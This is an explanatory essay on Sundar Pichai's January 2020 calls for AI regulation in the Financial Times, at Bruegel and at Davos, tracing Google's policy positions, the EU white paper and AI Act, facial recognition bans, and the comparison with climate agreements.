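# Sundar Pichai's call for AI regulation at Davos in January 2020

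## What Pichai said in January 2020

In January 2020 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, called on governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). He did so in a *Financial Times* article on 19 January, in a speech at a Brussels think tank on 20 January, and in a public conversation on 22 January at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He asked for rules that weigh possible harms against benefits and build on existing law where possible, and he wanted Europe and the United States to align their rules. Press reports often conflate the three occasions. His most quoted line that week repeated his claim from two years earlier that AI is more profound than fire or electricity.

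### The setting

Pichai had run Google since 2015 but had only recently become head of its parent company, Alphabet. On 3 December 2019, Alphabet (2019) announced that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, would stop managing the parent company and that Pichai would lead both firms, effective immediately.

Google had already written its own rules for AI after staff protests. In September 2017 the company had signed a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Pichai in April 2018, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

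That same month Google published its AI Principles, which began with seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy in its design, meet high scientific standards, and be made available only for uses that fit the other principles. Google also named four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that breaches "internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It could still go ahead with a technology likely to cause overall harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The company also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity,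 recruitment, and search and rescue. These principles were in force when Pichai spoke in 2020. Google removed the explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

Governments had meanwhile started drafting AI policy. On 7 January 2020 the White House released draft guidance for federal agencies on regulating AI and opened it to 60 days of public comment (Covington, 2020). *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), issued by the acting director of the budget office, gives agencies ten principles to consider. They range from public trust and fairness to flexibility and coordination between agencies, but the main emphasis is on restraint. Agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard.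 They should compare the risks of an AI system with those of whatever it would replace, and consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary. They should prefer voluntary standards where industry has agreed them. The guidance does not cover the government's own use of AI. AIhub's *USA releases proposed guidance for regulation of AI applications* (2020) lists limiting "regulatory overreach" as one of the guidance's three main goals.

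The European Commission, the EU's executive, was moving towards binding law. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised a new legislative approach to AI within 100 days of taking office on 1 December 2019, and had asked the commissioner Margrethe Vestager to coordinate it, as reported by Drozdiak (2020), in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*. The first step was a white paper, a document that sets out policy options before the Commission proposes a law. A draft leaked in the days before Pichai's article. Stolton, in *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, found five options in it:

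- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
- requirements for public authorities and for facial recognition
- binding requirements for high-risk applications
- changes to safety and liability law
- a system of public oversight that would involve national authorities

The draft leaned towards a combination of the last three options. It also raised the possibility of a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places, but did not recommend it.

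### The *Financial Times* article, 19 January

In *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, Pichai (2020) begins by recalling how each new machine changed his family's life when he was growing up in India. The telephone saved them long trips to the hospital for test results, the refrigerator reduced the time they spent preparing meals, and television let them see the cricket matches they had only been able to imagine from short-wave radio. He then gives three pieces of company news from that month: *Nature* had published Google research in which an AI model helped doctors spot breast cancer in mammograms more accurately, Google was using AI to make immediate local forecasts of rainfall, and Lufthansa was working with Google's cloud division to reduce flight delays.

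Pichai then says that the internal combustion engine let people travel but also caused more accidents, and that the internet spread information but also made it easier to spread misinformation. He concludes that people need to be "clear-eyed about what could go wrong" with AI, and names deepfakes (audio or video faked with AI) and "nefarious uses of facial recognition". He says no one company or industry can solve the problems ahead alone. The EU and the US are starting to develop proposals, and he says "international alignment" will be critical to making global standards work. That alignment requires agreement on core values. Companies such as his, he says, "cannot just build promising new technology and let market forces decide" what becomes of it.

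Pichai then makes the statement that drew headlines: "there is no question in my mind that artificial intelligence needs to be regulated". His reason is that "It is too important not to", and he leaves open only how to regulate it. 9to5Google's *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* includes the same wording in its coverage that day. The reason is weak, because many important things have no law of their own. His examples of the engine and the internet support his case better, because the makers of those technologies could not guarantee their benefits.

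Before turning to government, Pichai spends two paragraphs on Google's 2018 Principles and the tools that put them into practice, such as fairness tests and independent human-rights assessments of new products. "Principles that remain on paper are meaningless", he writes, and he urges other companies to adopt their own. He summarises Google's Principles loosely, saying they rule out AI that would "support mass surveillance", whereas the 2018 text rules out only surveillance that violates international norms. He does not mention weapons, the subject of the revolt that had preceded the Principles.

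Pichai then turns to the government's role. He writes that lawmakers need not start from scratch, because existing rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, can serve as a foundation. He says a good framework will cover safety, explainability, fairness and accountability, and will take "a proportionate approach" that balances potential harms, especially in high-risk areas, against social opportunities. It can give broad guidance and leave the details to each sector. He thinks existing frameworks are good starting points for medical devices such as AI-assisted heart monitors, while self-driving vehicles need new rules. 9to5Google pointed out that Alphabet had businesses in both fields. Pichai ends the article by offering regulators Google's expertise and claiming that the biggest risk may be failing to use AI's potential.

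### The Brussels speech, 20 January

The next day Pichai made much the same case in person at Bruegel, an economic think tank. The programme in Bruegel's *Partnering with Europe on responsible AI* (2020) scheduled a 20-minute keynote, followed by a 20-minute discussion with the think tank's director, Guntram Wolff. Bruegel also published a podcast with the two men under the same date, *AI in Europe* (Pichai and Wolff, 2020), so a remark that Pichai made "at Bruegel" can come from the keynote, the discussion or the podcast.

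News agencies worked mainly from the text of the keynote. Pichai repeated the sentence about there being no question in his mind, but changed the next one slightly, to "The question is how best to approach this." The agency reports do not quote "too important not to", so it is safest to attribute the phrase only to the article. Pichai also expanded the passage on proportion, saying that balancing harms against opportunities is especially important "in areas that are high risk and high value", according to Foo and Chalmers (2020), in *Google owner calls for 'proportionate approach' to AI regulation*. The article mentioned only high risk. The addition matters somewhat because it directs regulators to consider what a restriction would sacrifice in the areas where the case for restriction is strongest.

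Pichai was more concrete about Google's own conduct in the speech than in the article. He said that the company had released open datasets to help researchers build better deepfake detectors. He also said that Google Cloud was not offering general-purpose facial recognition APIs (interfaces that let customers' software use Google's) while it worked out policy and technical safeguards, Foo and Chalmers reported. He wanted companies to be involved when governments wrote the rules, saying, "I think going it alone won't work for anyone" (Malay Mail, 2020).

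Pichai gave no specific proposals, according to Daily Sabah's *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), an Associated Press story. That is fair if a proposal means a rule specific enough to write down and enforce. But he again named the GDPR and the rules for medical devices as laws to build on.

The date and the city were almost certainly deliberate, since the Commission's white paper was a month away. Pichai was due to see Vestager the same day, as well as Frans Timmermans, the commissioner in charge of the EU's climate plan. According to Drozdiak (2020), in *A.I. needs to be regulated*, Vestager was responsible for more than €8 billion in antitrust fines against Google, which the company was challenging, and now also oversaw the AI plans. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had a separate appointment with her that Monday. The news agencies filed their stories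 before Pichai's meetings, so their reports show that he planned to see the commissioners but not what they discussed.

### The Davos session, 22 January

Two days later Pichai spoke with Klaus Schwab, the founder and executive chairman of the World Economic Forum, in a session titled "An Insight, An Idea with Sundar Pichai". AI regulation was one of several subjects they discussed. The Forum's write-up, *This is the biggest risk we face with AI* (Harris, 2020), gives more space to quantum computing than to AI regulation.

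**AI and facial recognition.** Pichai called AI "one of the most profound things" that humanity is working on, "more profound than fire or electricity". He immediately raised its "real negative consequences", using the example of facial recognition, which can help find missing people but also enable mass surveillance. He said democratic countries should build on their shared values, test AI for bias and safety, and keep it accountable to people. Verdict has the longest quotations from this part of the conversation. BNN Bloomberg's *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) attributes the same remarks to "an interview" in Davos, so the session could be mistaken for a fourth occasion.

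**Early efforts by governments.** Pichai was encouraged that the Commission had made AI a priority, that the US had published principles "last week" (it was two weeks earlier), and that the OECD and the G20, two groups of large economies, were discussing the subject. He thought these efforts had "a lot of commonality" because they rested on common human values, though they needed to become more specific. He had a point about values, since the American guidance also covers privacy, civil liberties and fairness. But the two approaches differed on what regulators should do. The US government was telling its agencies to hold back from new rules, while the Commission was preparing binding ones. Pichai then compared AI with the climate, as a problem that needs a global framework.

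In 2019, Google had announced that it had reached "quantum supremacy", the point at which a quantum computer performs a task that ordinary computers cannot. Pichai expected quantum computers to help discover drugs by simulating molecules, and to make better batteries possible. He also hoped for a more efficient way to make fertiliser, whose production he said accounts for 2% of global carbon emissions. He warned that quantum computers would break existing encryption within five to ten years, and that the world would need quantum encryption to replace it.

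Schwab asked Pichai about Google's policy on privacy and on buying AI start-ups, citing the GDPR, California's new consumer privacy law and the worry that Google was buying up such companies, according to Disruption Banking's *“More Profound than Fire and Electricity.” AI by Alphabet*. Pichai called the GDPR "a great template" and said he was glad that Europe had taken the lead. A year earlier, the French data regulator had fined Google €50 million for breaching it. At Davos he was answering a question about personal data, whereas in the article and the speech he had offered the GDPR as a foundation for AI rules. He added that privacy "cannot be a luxury good" and that AI could help the company do its work with less data. On start-ups, he conceded that "with our scale rightfully comes scrutiny" but said that Google also invests in hundreds of them every year through its venture arms, as quoted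 in Competition Policy International's *US: Google’s Pichai talks antitrust, privacy concerns*.

Schwab closed by asking where Google would be in five years and whether it would be "a giant which sucks up everything." Pichai answered that Google grows only when other businesses do, that it had created $300 billion in economic opportunity in the US the previous year, and that Alphabet's newer ventures could take outside investors. His answer focused on partners and customers and left the question of market power largely unaddressed.

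On the same Wednesday, Pichai also said that healthcare offered the biggest potential for AI over the next five to ten years, according to Reuters' *Google CEO eyes major opportunity in healthcare, says will protect privacy* (2020). The accounts of the Schwab session do not include this remark, and he may have made it elsewhere in Davos.

The session is also easy to confuse with an earlier one. Schwab interviewed Pichai at Davos under the same title on 24 January 2018, according to the programme in World Economic Forum's *An Insight, An Idea with Sundar Pichai* (2018). Pichai said then that AI was "more profound than electricity or fire", according to World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). The order of the two nouns helps distinguish the 2018 quotation from the 2020 one. The other topics differ more. The 2018 talk began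 with an unnamed prime minister's remark that the world had only five real powers, one of them Google, as retold in 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai on Google being a global, but local company* (2018). It then covered where Google should pay its taxes, a €2.4 billion EU fine and extremist videos on YouTube, according to NDTV.

### From leaked draft to white paper

A new version of the Commission's draft, dated 21 January, the day after Pichai's speech, no longer contained the temporary ban on facial recognition, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The drafters had also narrowed the definition of high risk. In the leaked version, an application could qualify through either its sector or the harm it might do. In the new version, it had to belong to a listed sector, such as health, transport, police or law, and also pose a high risk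 in use. They added that the framework should not be "overly prescriptive", especially for the sake of smaller firms. High-risk applications would still need an ex ante assessment, a check that a system must pass before anyone sells or uses it.

The dates give little support to the idea that Pichai's visit led to the softer text. One day is a short time in which to redraft a Commission paper, and officials had already written in the December version that a ban "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". The European Commission published the final text, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on 19 February 2020. Critics attacked it the same day for leaving out the ban, as Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* records.

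## The kind of regulation he asked for

Pichai asked governments for proportionate regulation and a sectoral approach, and tended not to distinguish between them. Proportionate regulation sets the strictness of rules by weighing the likely harm of a use against the benefits people would lose if it were restricted. A sectoral approach regulates AI through each field's existing rules and regulators, so that the agency for medical devices checks a diagnostic tool and the transport agency checks a self-driving car. A government can adopt one without the other. The EU eventually chose horizontal regulation, a single law for AI across all fields, but still made the duties in it increase with the risk.

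Google already regulated itself through its AI Principles, but Pichai said it was not enough for companies to write and police their own rules. He did not ask for outright bans either, though a ban is proportionate when a use does great harm and little good. Under the principle of proportionality, anyone proposing a ban need only consider what would be lost by banning the use.

Pichai was inconsistent about regulating by sector. He recommended the GDPR as a "strong foundation", according to TechRadar's *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation*, but that law governs personal data in every field from hospitals to advertising. Google later argued against horizontal law in *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated policy paper that repeats Pichai's line about AI being too important not to regulate. It argues that no horizontal regulation covers mathematics or biology, so none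 should cover AI. But AI systems are products and services, and governments already apply laws on liability, discrimination and data to those in every sector. The paper's argument that sector regulators have relevant expertise is better. A health agency already understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do, and many supposed AI problems are common to any complex software.

### The argument, step by step

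Pichai never laid out his case formally, but the article and the speech contain these steps:

1. AI brings large benefits and real harms.
2. Neither market forces nor any one company can deal with the harms.
3. Governments must therefore regulate AI.
4. Restricting AI also has a cost, because people forgo its benefits.
5. The rules must therefore be proportionate.

Few people dispute the first step. The case for regulation depends on the second, and Google later retreated from part of it. Pichai had listed explainability as one of four things a good framework would cover. Google writes in its *Recommendations* that explainability generally needs little encouragement from regulators because people avoid systems they do not understand, so the market already rewards it. That may be true for a hospital choosing between two products, but not for someone whose bank turns down a loan on the advice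 of software that the bank chose.

The third step also doesn't follow from the second, because companies could agree on standards among themselves, which the White House preferred in its guidance, or courts could make them pay for damage afterwards. Pichai's best answer would be that a voluntary standard doesn't restrain a company that ignores it.

Pichai's call for proportionate regulation is weak because it is hard to reject. The Commission thought its own plans were proportionate, and Google praised them as proportionate in *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*. But people can agree that regulation should be proportionate and still disagree about who should measure the harm, when, and what they should compare it with. The Associated Press was right that Pichai left those questions open in January.

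### What Google told the Commission in May 2020

On 28 May 2020, Google gave much of the detail in a 45-page response to the white paper. Foo (2020) reported that Google wanted the EU to rely on current law, look for gaps "in the context of specific concrete problems", and fill them with rules built on existing legislation. Google also asked the Commission to leave the liability rules as they were and to avoid mandatory requirements on training data, which it said could clash with privacy and copyright law. It complained that the EU's definition of AI was too broad, according to Rappler.

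Google also asked for a "more carefully nuanced" definition of high risk than the white paper's two-part test of sector and use. Given its complaint about the definition of AI, Google was probably asking in part for a narrower definition of high risk. Others criticized the test for different reasons. The Scottish Government, in *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, called it clear but warned that its simplicity could cause problems in complex cases. The Open Society European Policy Institute (2021), part of a network of human rights funders, had told the Commission in June 2020 that a law confined to high-risk uses would be too narrow to protect people's rights.

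Google's most consequential request concerned the ex ante assessment. It wanted existing review bodies to extend their checks to AI rather than have a new procedure created, and said this would avoid duplicated work and probably be faster. This is sensible for medical devices, which already have a reviewer and a procedure. Where no existing rule clearly covered a high-risk use, Google proposed that companies assess themselves against official guidance on "due diligence", document the risks and what they had done about them, and possibly face more scrutiny after launch.

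Google expected such cases to be rare. Most countries, for example, forbid discrimination in hiring but have no agency that inspects recruitment software before an employer buys it. If many uses of AI are like this, Google's plan leaves much of the technology under something close to the self-regulation that Pichai had called insufficient. Google also responded to the Commission's preliminary impact assessment that September and, in July 2021, to its proposal for an AI law.

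### The *Recommendations*

The *Recommendations* give more detail. Google proposes to rate each use of AI by the severity of the possible harm (from negligible to catastrophic) and its likelihood (from very unlikely to very likely). Several combinations could count as high risk, including a catastrophic harm that is very unlikely and a minor one that is very likely.

Google's test is narrower than the Commission's in some cases and broader in others. An email system with AI features would be low risk even in a police station. Discriminatory profiling by an online shop could be high risk, though retail was not among the sectors that the Commission had in mind. But someone has to estimate the likelihood of harm, and for a new system with no record of accidents, the estimate may be little better than a guess. Google would also let companies pilot a product confidentially before any risk assessment,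 within the limits of existing sectoral rules.

Google believes an AI system should be judged against the people or processes it would replace. It calls this parity, but allows for a lower or higher standard in some cases. A less accurate system might be acceptable for sorting patients in a crisis when there are too few doctors. A self-driving car might have to be much safer than a human driver, because plenty of people can drive.

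Google says the deployer should carry out the assessment, since only the organisation using a system knows what the system is being used for. The company compares a supplier of AI components to a brickmaker, who cannot foresee every building the bricks will go into.

Google still accepts that regulation should impose some real duties. It agrees that deployers should document a risk assessment before launch and show it to regulators on demand. It accepts periodic audits by independent professionals, though of a company's procedures rather than its products, and it thinks people should easily be able to find out when AI plays a substantial part in a decision. Most of these duties would fall on Google's customers when Google supplies the system, and on Google when it runs the system itself.

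### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people have a cancer that shows up on a scan, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. Doctors miss 20% of the cancers in each group. An AI tool misses 10% in group A and 40% in group B. These made-up figures leave out false alarms, which a real assessment would have to include.

| | Cancers | Doctors miss | AI tool misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 180 | 90 |
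| Group B | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 130 |

A ban looks disproportionate. It would result in 70 fewer diagnoses overall, so a regulator who weighs total harm against total benefit would allow the tool, perhaps with conditions.

Google suggests that an AI system should at least match current standards of both accuracy and fairness. The tool is more accurate than the doctors, missing 13% of all cancers compared with their 20%, but it is less fair. Its miss rate is four times as high in group B as in group A, while the doctors serve both groups equally well.

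Fairness is the strongest objection to the tool. Twenty people in group B whom the doctors would have diagnosed now go undiagnosed, and better results for group A don't help them. Google accepts that better accuracy across the population may not justify a system that does significantly worse than existing methods for some subgroups. So under Google's own principles, reducing the total number of undiagnosed people is not enough to justify the tool.

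Rather than accept or reject the tool outright, the hospital could use it for group A and keep its doctors for group B. It would then miss 90 + 20 = 110 cancers, fewer than with either method alone, and neither group would be worse off. To do this, the hospital must know about the problem, be able to tell who belongs to which group, and be legally allowed to treat them differently.

That last condition is a strong objection to making risk assessment the deployer's job. A hospital that sees 50 of these cancers, in the same proportions, has five patients in group B. On average, its doctors would miss one of them and the tool would miss two, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. The developer can pool results from many hospitals, and it knows how many scans from group B it used in training. Google is right that a supplier of general-purpose components cannot foresee every use, but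 that excuse is much weaker for a tool built to find one disease. A sensible rule would give duties to both the developer and the deployer.

### Is failing to use AI the biggest risk?

Pichai gave his strongest warning about the downside of restriction at the end of his article, where he wrote that the biggest risk may be failing to use AI's potential. At Davos, according to Harris, he said that "the biggest risk with AI may be failing to work on it", because progress could affect billions of people. This slight difference matters because a government can hold back a product without stopping anyone's research.

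One reply is that endangering people is worse than failing to help them. In the cancer example, doctors without the tool would have missed the 90 people in group A whom it would save, while the 20 in group B would have been fine if the hospital had changed nothing. Most people feel that the hospital owes more to the 20 than it would if only the numbers mattered.

But the reply cannot be absolute, because it would then forbid a vaccine that saves thousands and seriously injures one. It also fits companies better than regulators, because a company that decides not to build a tool only fails to help, while a regulator who blocks a working tool stops someone else from helping, which needs its own justification. It seems right to give extra, but not unlimited, weight to harms that a new system causes.

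A more damaging problem for Pichai's claim is that he compares using AI with giving it up, and nobody in Brussels was proposing that Europe stop working on AI. The Commission was considering checks before launch, which would cause delay. Suppose that the 1,000 cancers are one year's cases and that an assessment takes six months. The delay loses 35 diagnoses, once. If the assessment uncovers the problem with group B and the hospital then uses the tool only for group A, it gains 20 diagnoses every year compared with using the tool for everyone, and makes up the loss in under two years. An assessment that finds nothing brings no gain to offset the lost diagnoses, and a slow one can lose many more. Giving up on AI altogether might well be the biggest risk, but that is little help in deciding whether a six-month assessment is worthwhile.

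### Facial recognition: a waiting period or a ban?

The leaked draft included a moratorium (temporary ban) on facial recognition that could have lasted up to five years. In Brussels, Pichai told the Bruegel audience that governments should tackle the technology "sooner rather than later" and provide a framework for it. According to a Reuters report in The Japan Times, he added, "It can be immediate but maybe there's a waiting period" before people think about how it is being used. "It's up to governments to chart the course", he said.

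Pichai was open to a moratorium on facial recognition, which is notable for the head of a company with an interest in the technology. But he said "maybe", named no length of time and left the decision to governments. Some coverage overstated his support. Reuters reported that the EU's proposal had "won backing" from him, and headlines repeated the claim, as in South China Morning Post's *Alphabet’s Sundar Pichai backs proposed EU facial recognition ban* (2020). In SC Media's *Alphabet CEO supports EU push to temporarily ban facial recognition*, the American Civil Liberties Union praises him for his support and calls on the United States to halt police use as well. GeekWire reported more accurately that he would defer to regulators.

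Google had already imposed a waiting period on itself. The Google Cloud pause that Pichai described in his speech dated from December 2018, and Biometric Update covered the decision in *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges*. (Reuters dated the announcement to "last month", a year too late.) The pause was limited, and Google Cloud later offered a tool for recognising celebrities after commissioning a human rights assessment of it.

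Microsoft sold facial recognition, and its president, Brad Smith, disliked the idea of a ban. He pointed out that charities use the technology to find missing children. He said nobody should ban it if there was a reasonable way to tackle the problem "with a scalpel instead of a meat cleaver". He wanted lawmakers to write rules against particular abuses, such as mass surveillance.

Smith almost certainly made the scalpel comparison at Microsoft's own centre in Brussels, so he and Pichai were not debating each other. SC Media places him at the same conference as Pichai, but Bruegel lists only Pichai and Wolff as speakers. Microsoft (2020) records that Smith spoke at the centre that day, in a public conversation about his book. Asked there about limiting facial recognition, he answered that the only way to improve a technology is to use it, and Reuters quotes that remark alongside the scalpel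 comparison.

Smith was in effect applying Pichai's own principle by weighing the benefits that a ban would forgo and looking for a rule that would preserve more of them. His argument depends on a narrowly targeted rule being workable, however, and there was reason that week to doubt that it was. The *New York Times* had just reported that American police forces were secretly using an app from a company called Clearview AI, which said it had collected billions of photographs of faces from websites. A rule against particular abuses works only if someone can detect them. Until someone can, a pause is arguably the proportionate measure. And if the technology improves through use, members of the public suffer from its errors in the meantime, often without having agreed to take part.

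The companies' positions soon grew closer. At Davos the next day, Smith called talk of a split overblown. In June 2020 he announced that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights", according to Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*. That was also a waiting period, although it covered one type of customer in one country. Google moved towards narrower rules. In the *Recommendations*, it distinguishes between using facial recognition to confirm a police officer's identity and using it to pick out suspects in a crowd, and asks regulators to judge each purpose separately.

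### What became of the moratorium

In its final white paper, the Commission classed remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces) as high risk in every sector, instead of proposing a moratorium. It also promised a public debate on whether anything could justify using the technology in public places. The Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

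The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people, including the missing children Smith had mentioned, and victims of crimes such as abduction; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even in these cases, they need a national law that permits it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Unlike the moratorium, which would have lapsed, the ban has no end date. It is also narrower, covering only live identification by law enforcement. Searching recorded footage for a face is classed as high-risk rather than banned. The Act also prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, as Clearview had done.

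On high-risk uses more generally, Google got some of what it had asked for. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. AI in medical devices goes through the existing review for those devices, and for most other high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, companies assess their own compliance. But the law applies across sectors and places most of the duties on developers. These include checking training data for bias, which might reveal the fault with group B before any hospital bought the tool. Deployers have fewer duties, including human oversight, and some must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

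The bans on live facial recognition by police and on collecting faces from the internet took effect on 2 February 2025 and remain in force in late 2026. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. On that timetable, developers of recruitment software would not have to comply until almost eight years after Pichai spoke in Brussels.

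## International alignment and the comparison with climate change

Pichai's phrase "international alignment" can mean at least three things. Two countries may agree on values, such as that a tool that ranks job applicants should be fair. They may also make their technical standards and legal duties compatible, so that a developer whose tool passes a bias test in one country does not have to repeat the process in the other. Or they may sign a binding treaty that obliges both governments to require the test. Agreement on values does not guarantee compatible rules or a treaty, as the American and European plans of January 2020 showed.

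### Which kind of alignment Pichai meant

In the *Financial Times* article, Pichai mainly wanted compatible standards, and he treated shared values as the way "to get there", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *CEO Sundar Pichai Wants the Government to Regulate Google's AI Efforts*. In Brussels he urged the United States and the EU to coordinate their regulatory approaches, Drozdiak reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) took him to mean that he wanted to avoid "a patchwork of laws around the world". None of this requires a treaty. The Guardian Nigeria's *Google chief urges ‘proportionate’ AI regulation* (2020) quotes him as saying in the speech that "All of us have to do this together", but that remark was about giving companies a say and doesn't require a treaty either.

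Pichai went further at Davos, where he told Schwab that AI needed a "global framework" and cited the 2015 Paris climate agreement as a reason for optimism. BNN Bloomberg paraphrased him as wanting international agreements similar to the Paris accord. In the remarks Verdict quoted, however, he used Paris as evidence that the world can come together, and did not explicitly ask for an AI treaty.

He was also unclear about who should take part. He began with "democratic countries with a shared set of values" and ended by predicting a pull towards convergence "regardless of who you are". Democracies could align their rules without China, but he had just said that "a set of countries" could not make the world safe.

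Google returned to compatible standards in its *Recommendations for Regulating AI*. It asks regulators for "coordinated (even if not identical) approaches" and expects several families of technical standards rather than one. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization would write these as voluntary standards, which governments could give legal force by citing them in regulations. Google says alignment would make AI systems easier to adopt and use across borders, and would stop regulators from hampering research or putting foreign products at a disadvantage. These are good reasons to harmonise rules on trade, but they are very different from the claim that no country can be safe alone.

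### The Davos argument

Put as premises and conclusions, the case Pichai made to Schwab runs roughly as follows:

1. The harms of AI cross borders.
2. No country or group of countries can therefore secure safety by itself.
3. A global framework is therefore needed.
4. Countries converge when a problem affects all of them, as the Paris Agreement shows.
5. AI affects all of them, so a global framework is also likely.

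The first three steps are about whether an agreement is needed, and the last two are about whether one is likely. Pichai didn't separate these questions when he said that without convergence "you won't be able to achieve peace and prosperity". That is a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that one is likely, because countries have often failed to reach agreements they needed.

### Shared and local harms

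A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever someone emits it. Few harms from AI are like that.

Among Pichai's own examples, a deepfake sent abroad is the closest parallel to climate change. The country where people watch it can order platforms to remove it, but may be unable to act against the person who made it. In 2023 Pichai said "there have to be consequences" for harmful deepfakes (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*). If the maker lives in another country, imposing those consequences depends on police cooperation and extradition.

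A biased hiring tool mostly harms applicants in the country where employers use it, and that country, or even a city, can act alone. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias before using them. Pichai could best reply that the developer may be abroad and unwilling to show a small country's regulator how it trained the tool. A large market can make disclosure a condition of sale, as the EU does, but a small one may need to rely on tests done elsewhere. This is a reason for shared standards that doesn't depend on the comparison with climate change.

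Domestic surveillance fits the comparison with climate change worst. The government that runs the system does the harm, and it may see the result as a benefit. Other countries can refuse to sell it cameras and software, and Pichai could fairly say that this works only if the main suppliers join in. But the suppliers would be acting against that government, and there is little reason to expect it to align its rules with theirs.

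Premise 1 is most plausible for dangers that Pichai did not mention at Davos, such as a model that helps someone write self-spreading malware or design a pathogen. So the argument is stronger for the frontier models of 2026 (the most capable general-purpose models) than for the facial recognition and deepfakes of 2020.

### What countries gain by staying out

Whether countries need an agreement on a safety rule depends on how much of the rule's benefit goes to the country that adopts it. Suppose there are ten similar countries, and each one that adopts the rule loses 3 units and prevents 10 units of harm. If all the harm would have fallen on that country, it comes out 7 ahead and should adopt the rule whatever the others do. If the harm would have spread evenly over all ten, the country loses 3 and gains only 1. Every country would be 7 better off if all ten adopted the rule, but a country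 that stayed out while the other nine adopted it would be 9 better off.

Climate policy and the AI dangers that spread across borders both have the second structure. The incentive to stay out may be even stronger for AI, because a country that stays out can also hope to win a commercial or military lead. If that lead is worth 4 units, staying out brings 13 units rather than 9.

The best defense of Pichai's position is that agreements can change these incentives. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. Countries with large markets could similarly refuse AI products from developers that skip agreed tests. This would have less effect on military AI, which governments may build for their own use.

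Climate policy can also work with fewer participants. The United States, China, India and the EU produce more than half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so those four could achieve a great deal without anyone else. By contrast, careful regulation in 190 countries may not help much against a pathogen designed with a freely downloadable model from one other country. Pichai's claim that a group of countries cannot secure safety is therefore truer of some AI risks than of climate change. A successful agreement on those risks is also harder to reach, since a single holdout matters more.

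### Checking compliance

Governments can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, and satellites provide a partial check. AI has no such simple measure. An inspector can't tell from outside whether a police force runs face recognition on its cameras, and anyone can copy a trained model in minutes.

Inspectors could plausibly monitor the largest systems by tracking chips and visiting data centres, because training a frontier model takes a lot of electricity and many specialised chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so any threshold for inspection would soon be out of date. The approach also does little about systems that are already trained.

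Pichai faced a voluntary version of this problem in March 2023, when an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months. Mollman (2023) reports in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* that he would not commit to a pause and doubted that companies could organise one collectively. His doubt was reasonable, and it also applies to governments unless they can check on one another.

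### What the Paris Agreement shows

The Paris Agreement is binding in a limited sense. Each country must submit a climate target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years. But countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. An AI agreement on this model would let each government write its own rules and report on them in a common format. That is close to what Google describes in the *Recommendations*, and much weaker than the term "global framework" implies.

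Pichai could reply that this weakness made the agreement possible. The earlier Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Almost every country joined Paris, and it probably did some good. When countries adopted it, projections pointed to 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C under existing policies, still far from the agreed goal of staying well below 2°C.

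The Paris Agreement was an awkward example of convergence even in January 2020. Only eleven weeks before Pichai spoke, the United States had given formal notice that it was leaving. It left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026.

### Later versions of the comparison

Pichai kept using the comparison. In a BBC interview in July 2021, he said that countries would not reach safety "on a unilateral basis because the world is connected", and that global frameworks would be necessary over time. Gizmodo also quotes him as saying that "everyone will get affected the same way, just like climate". But climate change affects countries differently, and threatens Bangladesh far more than Canada. The benefits of AI are uneven too, and the countries with the leading developers have the most to lose from restrictions. Pichai did caution that "nothing is a given", which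 he had not done at Davos.

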